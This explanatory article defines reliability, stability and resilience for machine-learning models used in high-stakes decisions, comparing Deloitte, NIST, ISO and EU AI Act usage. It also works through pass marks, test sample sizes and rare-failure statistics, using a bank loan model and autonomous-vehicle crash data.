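# Reliability, stability and resilience: testing machine-learning models before high-stakes use

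## What reliability, stability and resilience each ask of a model

Reliability, stability and resilience are criteria for judging whether a machine-learning model is fit for decisions with serious consequences, such as who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first or when a vehicle brakes. A reliable model stays accurate over time, a stable one keeps working under stress and in unusual cases, and a resilient one is hard to manipulate. These definitions come from *Ensuring Reliable AI in Real World Situations*, a paper Deloitte's German firm published in June 2022. Standards bodies and lawmakers define some of these terms differently.

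### Models, data and two kinds of error

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which developers build a system that learns a task from data, rather than programming the task step by step. "Learning" has a narrow technical sense here. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a glossary by European and American experts, describes it as optimising a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers supply examples, called the training data, and a loss function, which scores how bad each output is. A computer then adjusts the parameters until the total loss is low. The result is a trained model, a rule that turns inputs into outputs and, in most systems, stays fixed until someone trains it again.

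Suppose a bank builds such a model from its past consumer loans. Each record holds what the applicant put on the form (income, debts, job, years at the current address) and whether the borrower later repaid. The model estimates a new applicant's probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone above a cut-off. Before training, the bank set aside 20,000 of the records as test data. The bank needs them because a model can fit its training records closely and still do badly on new people, which is called overfitting. Deloitte describes an overfitted model as one that succeeds only in "predicting the past".

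Of the 20,000 borrowers in the test data, 1,000 defaulted. The model would have refused 700 of them and approved the other 300. It would also have refused 1,200 people who repaid. If a "positive" is a predicted default, the 1,200 are false positives and the 300 are false negatives. These 1,500 mistakes give the model an accuracy of 92.5%, which is lower than the 95% accuracy of a model that approves everybody and makes only 1,000 mistakes.

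The two errors cost the bank different amounts. Turning away a good customer loses it some interest, while a default may lose it most of the loan. If a false positive counts as 1 and a false negative as 10, the bank's model has a total cost of 4,200 and the model that approves everybody a cost of 10,000. Deloitte gives the example of fraud detection, where an algorithm that minimises the number of errors produces about as many missed frauds as false alarms, although a missed fraud is far more expensive. How to weigh the errors depends on the use. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that a filter selecting harmless videos for children should rather lose some acceptable videos than show a harmful one, whereas a shop looking for thieves may accept false alerts to miss fewer thieves.

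Test data can only show how a model performs on people like those in the records. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model receives in use and the cases its developers built or tested it on, and it is called drift when it develops over time. For a bank's lending model, x is what the model receives about an applicant and y is whether the applicant later repays or defaults. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of applicants, P(x), such as when the bank opens a branch near a university and many more students apply. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the chance of default given the same form. For example, a job in construction may signal a safe borrower one year and a risky one the next. Concept shift is worse for a lender because the incoming forms can look entirely normal while the predictions go wrong.

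One good test score is also weaker evidence than it seems because of under-specification, which Deloitte lists among the common causes of failure. Several quite different models can perform equally well on the same test data and then behave differently in use. For example, two candidates for the bank's loan model might both make 1,500 mistakes in 20,000, with one relying heavily on income and the other on postcode. The bank can't tell from the total which model will keep working despite a local factory closure, a typing error or a dishonest broker.

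### The Deloitte definitions

Deloitte proposes that an AI system should meet three criteria before anyone considers it ready for a real-world environment.

- Reliability: prediction accuracy "meets expectations consistently over time", without too many oversights or false alarms.
- Stability: the model performs well both in general and under stress, for instance in edge cases, and is not overly sensitive to naturally occurring noise.
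- Resilience: nobody can easily manipulate the model's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, whether in the code or in the training data.

An edge case is a rare or extreme input that still lies within the model's intended use. For the bank, it might be an applicant who earns a year's income in three months of harvest work. Noise is small random variation in the inputs, such as a rounded salary or a mistyped digit. The definition of stability excludes targeted noise, which Deloitte assigns to resilience.

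The paper, whose named contacts are David Thogmartin, Patrick Spitzer and Jonas Körner, also presents the firm's product, AI Qualify, a software version of its testing method that scores a model on each criterion. The later pages mostly describe this tool. The paper supports the criteria with argument and illustration, but gives no evidence that models which satisfy them fail less often in service. The criteria are therefore best taken as a vocabulary, which is useful because each word refers to a different kind of change.

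Reliability concerns whether a model stays accurate as the cases it sees in ordinary use change over time. Stability concerns conditions that are harder or rarer than average. Nobody chooses these changes or conditions in service, but a tester has to choose the harder or rarer conditions beforehand, because waiting for them to occur could take years. Resilience concerns changes made by someone who looks for the one that does the most damage or brings them the most profit.

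### The same distinction in notation

Let f be the trained model and L(f(x), y) the loss from its output on a case with input x and true outcome y. For the bank, L is 0 for a correct decision, 1 for refusing a good borrower and 10 for lending to one who defaults. Let Err(t) be the expected loss per case in period t, and Err(c) the expected loss per case under condition c, such as "one field of the form contains a typing error" or "unemployment has doubled". The bank sets the pass thresholds r, s and a before testing.

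Reliability: Err(t) ≤ r for every period t in the planned time of use.

Stability: Err(c) ≤ s for every condition c in a written list C.

A model f is resilient if its worst-case loss under attack, averaged over cases (x, y), is at most a. The worst-case loss for each case is the largest value of L(f(x′), y) over A(x), the set of altered inputs x′ that the attacker can produce.

On the bank's test data, the expected cost is 4,200 / 20,000, or 0.21 per applicant. A reliability requirement might be that this figure stays below 0.25 every quarter.

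An average can hide a high error rate in a small group, so stability needs its own list of conditions. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 test borrowers were seasonal workers, and the model was wrong about 80 of them, or 40%. It was wrong about 1,420 of the other 19,800, or about 7.2%. If it had done as well on seasonal workers as on everyone else, its overall error rate would have been 7.2% instead of 7.5%. That difference would be barely noticeable in a quarterly accuracy report, even though the model is close to a coin toss for seasonal workers. The model could therefore pass on reliability for years while failing on stability.

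The stability line sets a limit on the error itself. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes a common alternative, which is to compare accuracy on clean and disturbed data and call a model more robust the smaller the gap. The gap is informative but can mislead on its own. A model that drops from 95% to 90% under noise has a gap of five points, and one that drops from 80% to 79% has a gap of one, yet the first model is more accurate in both conditions. The paper also notes that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another.

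Resilience differs from the other two in that its formula has a maximum inside the average. For every applicant the tester has to find the worst permitted alteration, and the result depends heavily on A(x). If A(x) contains only the original form, the attacker has no power and the formula reduces to ordinary expected error, but if it contains every conceivable form, no useful model can pass. Defining A(x) therefore means specifying a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. An attacker who can reach the training data may also commit data poisoning, tampering with the examples to change what the model learns. The maximum is then taken over altered training sets, and the error is that of the model trained on each one.

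Deloitte instead measures resilience by the amount of noise needed to change the model's decision. This distance, d(x), is the size of the smallest alteration for which f(x′) differs from f(x). The two measures are related, because an attacker who can make alterations up to size e can overturn the decision on x exactly when d(x) is no larger than e. But d(x) does not depend on whether the original decision was right. The model that approves everybody has perfect resilience by this measure, because no alteration changes its output, yet it lends to all 1,000 defaulters. The distance is therefore useful only alongside a measure of error. Deloitte's own definition of resilience is also broader, since it includes vulnerabilities in code and training data, which d(x) does not measure.

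### Cases on the border

Some ordinary situations don't fit clearly under any one of these definitions, and how we classify them affects what a tester has to do.

Suppose a loan applicant's monthly income is 2,400 but the form reads 3,400. If a clerk mistyped the figure, the error is natural noise and belongs to stability. If the applicant entered the wrong figure to get the loan, it belongs to resilience. The record is identical in both cases, so the data alone can't distinguish them. Suppose also that the form has 20 fields, each of which could go wrong in five ways, and that exactly one of these 100 possible errors turns a rightly refused application into an approval. An error picked at random causes the wrong approval one time in 100, while someone who knows which error works can cause it every time. If a wrong approval costs the lender 10, the expected cost is 0.1 for a random error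 and 10 for a deliberate one. A tester who tries a few dozen random errors may well find no problem, which is fair evidence about clerical mistakes but very weak evidence about fraud.

A new hospital scanner is harder to classify. Nolte and colleagues use an upgraded X-ray machine as an example of natural distribution shift, because the new machine can alter the format or look of the images. Tamponi and colleagues list the scanner model, along with patient size and radiation dose, among the variations that a system reading computed tomography images may have to withstand. Resilience doesn't apply, because nobody is attacking the model. Whether the case falls under reliability or stability depends on what the hospital knew in advance. If it expects to use machines from three manufacturers, those machines belong in its operating envelope (the written list of users, inputs and conditions for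 which it approves the model), and images from all three belong in a stability test before anyone relies on the output. If a machine that nobody anticipated arrives two years later, the change appears as a fall in accuracy over time, and only continued reliability checks will catch it.

Suppose applicants learn that the bank's model favours people with low credit-card balances. Some pay down their cards and keep them down, which changes x and probably improves y too, since they now owe less. This is an ordinary shift in the applicant pool. Others borrow from a cousin, clear the card the day before applying and run the balance up again a week later, which changes x but not y. Their forms may be truthful and they haven't broken into anything, but they made the change deliberately to influence the decision. It therefore seems right to test for this under resilience, by including it in the threat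 model as an easy alteration open to any applicant. The bank should also watch for it under reliability, because once enough people do it, the relationship between a low balance and y will differ from the one in the training data, which is concept shift.

Nolte and colleagues call the wider pattern a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence the data it later receives. Their example is a film recommender whose suggestions gradually change what its users like. Lending adds another problem, because the bank observes repayment only from people it lent to. If it retrains on its own recent loans, the new training data will be missing the people the old model refused, and the bank may never discover a mistaken refusal.

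Finally, a slow change can end in an extreme. If interest rates rise by a quarter of a point each quarter for five years, no single quarter looks like a shock, but by the end rates are five points higher and the bank is lending in conditions that none of its training records contain. Reliability monitoring covers the gradual change, provided that the bank compares every quarter with the fixed pass mark r. If it only compares each quarter with the one before, each small slippage could look tolerable. For stability, the bank can put "rates five points higher" on the list C on the first day and estimate how the model would behave there without waiting five years. The bank needs both checks, because the stress test may rest on wrong guesses about how borrowers will behave, and monitoring finds the trouble only after the loans have gone out.

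### How other sources use the words

Standards, statutes and vendors' brochures arrange these terms differently, and even the Deloitte paper is inconsistent. When Deloitte moves from defining the criteria to testing them, it renames them "reliability of specification", "stability of features" and "resilience to edge-case vulnerabilities". The test puts edge cases under resilience, but the definitions five pages earlier put them under stability.

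The move has a plausible explanation. In the resilience step, the tool searches for small changes that overturn a decision. It finds two kinds of oddity: applicants so close to the cut-off that almost any change alters the outcome, and decisions that respond the wrong way, as when a lower income turns a refusal into an approval. Deloitte treats the wrong-way decisions as exceptions or edge cases. But these are weak spots in the model, whereas the seasonal worker is a rare kind of person. An applicant can be typical and still sit right at the cut-off. A bank that ran only this search could find many weak spots without learning that its model fails on harvest workers.

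The test procedure also leaves time out of reliability. The reliability step measures how under-confident the model is when it is right and how over-confident it is when it is wrong. These are sensible things to measure, but they describe the model at a single moment. The paper covers drift detection separately, as monitoring after release. A high reliability score from the tool therefore does not show that a model is reliable as the paper defines it.

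The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses different categories. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk-management framework that NIST is now revising, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, which is close to Deloitte's meaning. It has no entry for stability. The nearest term is robustness, the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, including uses that nobody initially anticipated. Robustness therefore covers more than edge cases, which by definition fall within the intended use. A bank cannot realistically test its consumer-loan model for every use that a future employee might find for it, but it can make sure that the model does little harm in unintended uses.

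NIST and Deloitte define resilience very differently. For NIST, a resilient system withstands unexpected adverse events or changes, or maintains its functions and degrades "safely and gracefully" when necessary, then returns to normal. Security includes resilience and adds measures to avoid, protect against and respond to attacks. For example, the bank's feed of credit records might fail one morning, leaving staff to handle urgent applications by hand until the feed returns at noon and the model resumes. The lending system would have shown resilience by NIST's definition. The outage would not be evidence either way by Deloitte's, because nobody tried to manipulate the system. Conversely, a model that no fraudster can fool might run on a server that takes a week to restart. Recovery depends largely on the system around a model, including its backups and staff, so testing the model alone will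 not show whether the system can recover.

NIST took most of these definitions from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), an international vocabulary also known as TS 5723, and adapted the one for resilience. Its committee kept two entries each for reliability and resilience, explaining that it had retained several definitions of some terms for different domains. The vocabulary does not list "stability" among the characteristics of trustworthiness. A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2024) defines resilience as the ability to provide required capability "when faced with adversity", which includes anticipating, resisting and recovering from it. NIST's online glossary for computer security lists about ten definitions from government documents. Several of them cover deliberate attacks, accidents and natural events together, without Deloitte's distinction between a clerk's mistake and a fraudster's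 lie.

For a lender in the EU, European law carries the most practical weight. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the main obligations for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, uses "resilient" for two different duties, as the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows. Under paragraph 4, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Under paragraph 5, they must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The listed attacks include data poisoning and adversarial examples,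 which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. Paragraph 1 also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

In a legal and technical analysis, Nolte and colleagues match paragraph 4 to non-adversarial robustness, meaning steady performance despite natural shifts and noise, and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to intentional changes. These roughly correspond to what Deloitte calls stability and resilience. The fit is imperfect because paragraph 4 also covers broken components, for which it mentions backup and fail-safe plans, and paragraph 5 also covers the theft of confidential information, which need not change any decision. The applicant who clears a credit card for a week is also hard to describe as an unauthorised third party, so the bank might satisfy a narrow reading of paragraph 5 and still have a model that any well-informed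 customer can manipulate.

The Act's use of "as resilient as possible" for faults and plain "resilient" for attacks may matter too. Nolte and colleagues read the difference as a somewhat stricter duty for faults, and suggest as a reason that providers largely control faults but not attackers. They do not take "as possible" to mean perfection, since the Act elsewhere accepts some remaining risk. They find no definition of "consistently" in the Act and propose low variance of a metric over time as one possible reading. A reliable model would also have to meet a required level on that metric, since a loan model that misjudges 30% of applicants every quarter has no variance in its error rate.

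Part of the confusion is historical. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group put resistance to attack under "technical robustness", but two years later the Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues find that one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, still follows the older usage. The 2026 amendments did not resolve this, since the text of Article 15 is unchanged in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. There is also no technical standard to rely on yet. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project on the robustness part of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Meanwhile, people who need a checklist write their own. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for example, puts stress tests,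 drift detection and the deliberate injection of faults under a single heading, "Resilience & Reliability".

"Robustness" is the most loosely defined of these words. Tamponi and colleagues collect definitions that range from insensitivity to errors in a model's own parameters, through steady predictions when someone swaps words in a text, to accuracy on held-out test data. A technical report that the EU has adopted as a standard describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, although no model does this. Tamponi and colleagues recommend asking "robustness of what?" and "robustness to what?" whenever the word comes up. A vendor who says only that a loan model is "robust" or "resilient" has answered neither question. For the bank, a usable answer would be that the average cost per applicant (of what) rises by no more than 0.03 when one field in each form contains a random typing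 error (to what).

A test plan can use almost any set of labels as long as each label has one meaning throughout. Deloitte's original definitions work well for this, with edge cases kept under stability and recovery after a failure given its own label. The table shows where each source puts the same four concerns.

| Source | Accuracy over time | Natural stress, noise and rare cases | Deliberate manipulation | Recovery after a failure |
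|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, definitions | Reliability | Stability | Resilience | No term |
| Deloitte, test procedure | Separate drift monitoring | Stability for noise; resilience for edge cases | Resilience | No term |
| NIST | Reliability | Robustness; resilience for unexpected events | Security, which includes resilience | Resilience |
| Article 15, European Commission | Consistent performance | Robustness ("as resilient as possible") | Cybersecurity ("resilient against attempts") | Backup and fail-safe plans, under robustness |
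| Nolte and colleagues | Low variance of a metric, as one reading | Non-adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness, as part of cybersecurity | Backup plans, as part of the system's robustness |

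## Setting pass marks and deciding how much test evidence is enough

Before testing its loan model, the bank has to write down what counts as a failure, which applicants and conditions the approval will cover, how it will score the model and what score is good enough. A bank that decides these after seeing the results can almost always find a definition under which the model passes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope (the conditions the claim covers) and documented evidence. They use "reliability" to mean dependable behaviour, including under disturbances and attacks, so their rule also applies to stability and resilience.

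### What counts as a failure

A bank has to define "default" before it can count defaults. One borrower may pay ten days late, another may miss two instalments and catch up, and a third may stop paying for good. Suppose the bank counts a loan as defaulted if the borrower misses three monthly payments in a row within a year of receiving the money. If it counted a single missed payment instead, the same model would have many more failures with the same borrowers. The one-year limit excludes a loan that goes bad in month 14, but a longer limit would make the bank wait longer for every result.

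The definition also has to cover abstention, where the model passes an application to a loan officer instead of deciding it. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a text-generating system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands over to a person. The bank could adopt the same rule, but it would need to cap referrals, because a model that referred every application would never fail.

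Some failures are much worse than others. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Risk is the probability of a failure multiplied by the average severity of failures. If 3% of one model's loans default and the average loss per default is €2,000, the risk is €60 per loan. If 2% of another model's loans default and the average loss per default is €5,000, the risk is €100 per loan, so the second model is riskier even though fewer of its loans default. An average is a poor guide when a few failures are catastrophic and the rest are harmless, which Pan and colleagues describe as common among AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools). In that case it makes sense to set a separate limit for the worst kind of failure.

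### Writing the operating envelope

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that a useful claim of dependability must be explicit, because "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions." The operating envelope lists the conditions. The bank's envelope might cover adults living in the country who want to borrow between €1,000 and €25,000 for up to five years. It might also require credit records less than 30 days old and national unemployment between 3% and 9%. It might include seasonal workers but exclude people self-employed for less than a year, whose applications go to a loan officer.

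Every exclusion makes the tests easier to pass and the model less useful. Leaving out seasonal workers, for example, would improve the model's scores, but somebody would still have to decide on their applications. The software also needs to enforce the envelope. A written limit of €25,000 gives no protection if the software accepts a loan request for €60,000 and returns a decision.

Even inside the envelope, the mix of cases can change. If the share of seasonal workers rose from 1% to 10%, and the model's error rates stayed at 40% for them and 7.2% for everyone else, its overall error rate would rise from 7.5% to about 10.5%. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes that, to account for such changes when designing test data, developers divide a task into scenarios, state how severe the harm could be in each, and require the product of harm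 and probability to stay below a tolerance across a range of possible mixes. The bank can do a rough version of this by recalculating its results for several plausible mixes of applicants.

### Choosing a metric and a cut-off

The National Academies say that machine-learning researchers usually evaluate a model only on its accuracy at the task. This can go badly wrong when some errors are worse than others. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, includes a rubric for assessing machine-learning systems. Its signs of high risk include badly set decision thresholds and a metric that doesn't match the system's purpose.

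For example, the loan model estimates each applicant's probability of default, q, and the bank refuses applicants above a cut-off. A default costs the bank 10 and turning away a good borrower costs 1, so approving an applicant has an expected cost of 10q and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − q. The bank should therefore refuse when 10q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above 1/11 (about 9%). A bank that only wanted to minimise the number of errors would refuse when q was above 50%. Both rules assume that the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the people given a 9% chance of default do default.

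Here is how four cut-offs might perform on the bank's test data. The 9% row is the model described earlier.

| Refuse above | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Total errors | Total cost | Default rate among approved loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 40 | 940 | 980 | 9,440 | 4.7% |
| 9% | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 | 4,200 | 1.7% |
| 3% | 4,000 | 150 | 4,150 | 5,500 | 1.0% |

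The 50% cut-off makes the fewest errors but approves 940 of the 1,000 borrowers who default. If the model never gave anyone a probability above 50%, as can easily happen when only one borrower in 20 defaults, the rule that minimises errors would refuse nobody, so it would make the expensive error of lending to a defaulter as often as possible. The 9% cut-off makes about one and a half times as many errors as the 50% cut-off but costs less than half as much.

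### The bank's pass marks

The bank fixes three pass marks before testing:

- Reliability: in every quarter tested, at most 4% of approved loans default within a year.
- Stability: under each stress on a written list, the default rate is at most 2 percentage points higher, so at most 6%.
- Resilience: changing fields that the applicant controls can turn at most 5% of refused applications into approvals.

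The bank has to base these numbers on what it can afford, because it can't derive them from statistics alone. If a good loan earns 1 and a default loses 10, then 100 approved loans with four defaults earn 96 and lose 40, leaving 56 to cover staff, buildings and profit. With six defaults, 34 is left, which the bank judges it could survive on for a bad year, and with about nine, nothing is left.

The first two marks use the default rate among approved loans because the bank can still measure it after release, when it will no longer learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. But a model can keep this rate low by refusing nearly everyone, so for tests on old loans, where the bank knows every outcome, it also keeps the earlier limit of 0.25 on the average cost per applicant. Suppose all 1,000 defaults in the test data came within the first year. Approving everybody and the 50% cut-off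 both break the 4% limit. The 3% cut-off meets that limit easily but costs 0.275 per applicant. Of the four options, only the 9% cut-off meets both limits, with a cost of 0.21 per applicant.

For stability, the bank adds the extra 2 points to the 4% limit, not to the model's ordinary default rate. Otherwise, a model that went from 1.7% to 3.8% under stress would fail, while one that went from 4% to 5.9% would pass.

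### How many cases a clean test needs

Some failures should hardly ever happen, such as approving an application that the bank's rules forbid. If the bank tests the model on n such applications and the model refuses them all, how low a failure rate has the bank demonstrated?

Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that the model handles one case correctly is 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, the chance that it handles all n correctly is (1 − p)^n. The bank wants enough cases that a model with a failure rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

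(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% the answer is 298.07, so the bank needs 299 independent cases without a failure. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, it needs 29,956. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n cases without a failure, the bank can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 100 cases without a failure only rule out rates above about 3%.

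The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of 299 would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance would also depend on what the bank believed before the test.

The 299 cases have to come from the population the claim is about. A random sample of that size would contain about three seasonal workers and would provide almost no evidence about them, so the bank has to sample rare groups deliberately.

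Requiring zero failures can also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 cases without a failure. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A bank that expects its model to be only somewhat better than the limit needs a larger test that allows a few failures.

### When the model does fail

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, give the general formula. If a test of N cases allows up to k failures and R = 1 − p is the reliability to demonstrate, the confidence is

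C = 1 − Σ (from i = 0 to k) [N! / (i! (N − i)!)] × R^(N−i) × (1 − R)^i

The sum is the chance that a model with a failure rate exactly at the limit would fail k times or fewer. To show a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the bank needs 299 cases if it allows no failures, 473 if it allows one and 628 if it allows two.

The bank has to choose k, the number of failures it will allow, before testing starts. Suppose it plans for 299 cases, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473, passing the model if there are no more failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this two-stage procedure about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Further extensions would raise this figure more.

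Ordinary defaults need a slightly different treatment, since the bank expects some every quarter. Suppose 60 of 2,000 approved loans default in one quarter and 12 of 400 in another. The observed rate is 3% in both, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 3.7% in the larger quarter and 4.8% in the smaller one. If the pass mark means "the observed rate is at most 4%", the model passes in both quarters. If it means "we can be confident that the true rate is at most 4%", the model passes only in the larger quarter, because 400 loans are too few to rule out a higher rate. The stricter reading is better for a high-stakes decision, because a model whose true rate is exactly 4% would pass under the looser one about half the time. The bank should write down which reading it intends.

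If a model must pass in every quarter, the bank will sometimes reject a sound one unless each quarter contains a lot of data. A model with a 95% chance of passing each quarter has only a 66% chance of passing eight in a row, if the quarters are independent. The requirement still errs on the safe side, because it doesn't make it any easier for a bad model to pass.

### Cases that fail together

All of these formulas assume independent cases, but borrowers aren't independent. When a factory closes, many of its workers default in the same month. Suppose 300 test applications come from 30 employers, ten from each, and outcomes for people with the same employer have a correlation of 0.1. A standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 applications count as about 158 independent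 ones, and a clean test supports a limit of 1.9% rather than 1%. All the loans from one quarter also share the same economy, so adding more of them can't show how the model would do in a different quarter.

Pan and colleagues found a real case in which extra variation changed a conclusion. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode and usually do not involve a crash. Pan and colleagues took 479 of these events from December 2017 to November 2019, together with each company's monthly mileage, and modelled the number of events N for company m in month t as

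N ~ Poisson(exp(α + βt) × miles)

Each company has its own α and β, and a negative β means that the company's disengagement rate per mile is falling. For Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the estimate of β was −0.021 (standard error 0.011), or about 2% fewer disengagements per mile each month. This was only weak evidence of improvement, since the estimate was about 1.9 standard errors below zero.

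A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, so the ratio of actual to expected variation, φ, should be close to 1. For Waymo it was 2.03. Correcting for this by multiplying the standard error by the square root of φ raised the standard error to 0.016. The estimate was then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, so the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance.

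| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | β, with corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −0.021 (0.016) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −0.072 (0.012) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −0.146 (0.042) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.008 (0.023) |

The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI were still evident after the correction. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues recommend continued monitoring instead of reporting progress. A 2% monthly improvement is still the best single estimate, so the result doesn't show that Waymo's cars had stopped improving. The correction doesn't explain the extra variation, which could come from changes in routes or in the fleet. The number of disengagements also depends partly on the human test driver, who may take over too early or miss a dangerous situation.

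The table also shows why a count needs a measure of exposure beside it. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove far more miles than the others. Crash counts need mileage too, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that studies of crash rates can only cover the operators that publish it. Likewise, "70 defaults this quarter" means little to the bank without the number of loans.

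### Failures too rare to test for

Under the rule of three, a very low permitted failure rate can require an impractical amount of testing. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

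Answering other questions takes far more driving. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, a tester would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving, in which about 96 deaths would be observed. If the vehicles are really 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. If they are only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries by test-driving alone before release.

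Fleets have grown much larger since then. In 2016 Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, according to the company. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three such crashes against an expected 58, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

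These miles support a strong claim about serious crashes in those cities. They aren't direct evidence about deaths on all American roads, which Kalra and Paddock asked about, because the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, a limit that analysts raised in a report by Quartz (2026). Waymo also collected these miles while carrying passengers, so nobody had them when deciding whether to let the first driverless car onto the road.

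Rare failures take more test evidence to measure than common ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, which is enough to compare the two. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) calculates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its cars had driven there. The cars had none, according to ArenaEV, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the cars are safer. Over the same miles, they did have a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes of any severity, which are more common.

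Aircraft software engineers met this problem decades earlier. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, so a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

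Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the trend doesn't avoid this problem. In one program Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults are rarer, so they take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

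Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a tester may conclude from perfect performance. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the tester knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the tester would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

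### What prior evidence can add

The formula changes if the tester already knows something relevant, for example that the same team has built similar systems that worked well. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior belief with test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that when the claim is ambitious, the conclusion has to rest mostly on the prior belief. If a tester wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will only test for a thousand, they essentially have to believe in those odds before testing starts.

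A good track record rarely justifies that much belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a bank's last ten models all met their pass marks, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. That is useful but far from enough to support a one-in-a-million claim, and it assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity for software. In their analysis, combining a good track record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

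Logical proof can replace sampling for some simple parts of a system. The bank doesn't need 30,000 test cases to trust a short hand-written rule that rejects applicants under 18, because a programmer can check the rule's logic directly. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings. Proving the age rule correct wouldn't help if an application form had the wrong date of birth.

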